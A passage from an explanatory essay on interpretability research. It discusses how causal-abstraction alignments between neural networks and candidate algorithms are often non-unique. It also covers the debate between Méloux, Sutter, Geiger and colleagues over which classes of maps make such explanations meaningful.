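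The search for alignments used only groups of whole neurons, without rotations or reversible networks. Restricting the map may therefore prevent it from introducing variables that the network doesn't have, but it still leaves more than one possible answer.

The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

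These counts need some care, partly because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network that stores a variable twice would therefore have two incompatible explanations that are both correct. XOR is also unusually easy to explain by accident, since it has only four kinds of input and two answers. There is less evidence for larger networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they couldn't search the whole network or count its alignments.

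Both algorithms passed, which matters for identifying shared variables. Under all 159 alignments, the tested inputs are interchangeable at the sites in question, but what the inputs share differs between alignments. An experimenter who had tried only one of the algorithms would have confidently named its variables, with no sign that the other algorithm fitted equally well.

Choosing the smallest circuit or the simplest algorithm doesn't resolve this, because several candidates are often equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. It is more useful to look for inputs on which the surviving candidates make different predictions, as a well-chosen pair can distinguish X + Y from X. If none exist, the experimenter can still claim that the inputs share something at that site, but should list the variables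 that fit.

### Explanations relative to a class of maps

Geiger and colleagues, several of whose earlier papers developed the theory of causal abstraction, accept most of this. They compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem to an argument made by the philosophers Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. Putnam and Searle argued that if we can match physical states to computational states however we like, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues therefore make the choice of maps part of the claim, so that a network implements an algorithm relative to rotations, for example, or relative to all invertible functions. They agree that if we allow every invertible function, a network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task.

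They don't regard this as a failure of the theory, because even a very contrived map lets the experimenter change one variable and leave the others alone. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains something. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untried inputs, with new versions of the task, or after further training. They expect such predictions to succeed only if the variables correspond to something native to how the network works. Their main example is the successful predictions for prices in lira, which used linear maps.

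Their claim that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible networks, is true of the algorithm that copies the first object. But the same maps learned most of the other algorithms with little difficulty, so the claim supports their argument less than it seems to.

Accurate prediction also isn't enough to choose between algorithms. The algorithm with the square predicts the adding network's output for every input, because its answer is always X + Y. The case against it is that a shorter algorithm predicts the same outputs. Geiger and colleagues expect simple algorithms to predict new behaviour better, partly because learning seems to favour compact solutions, but they leave open which maps suit which networks and tasks.

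A stricter definition of abstraction might help. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose one that compares the parts of the two models as well as their behaviour under interventions. Each mechanism of the high-level model must correspond to a specific part of the low-level one, and the two must agree step by step. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard, and it isn't yet clear whether the definition would exclude a map that does the computation itself.

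Until someone settles which maps are acceptable, anyone who claims that two inputs share a variable should state the class of maps they used. For example, if the claim is that two inputs share X + Y relative to rotations of layer 7, another researcher can check it and can also check whether the same search succeeds on a random network. If the map can be any invertible function, the claim is true of nearly any network that can add.
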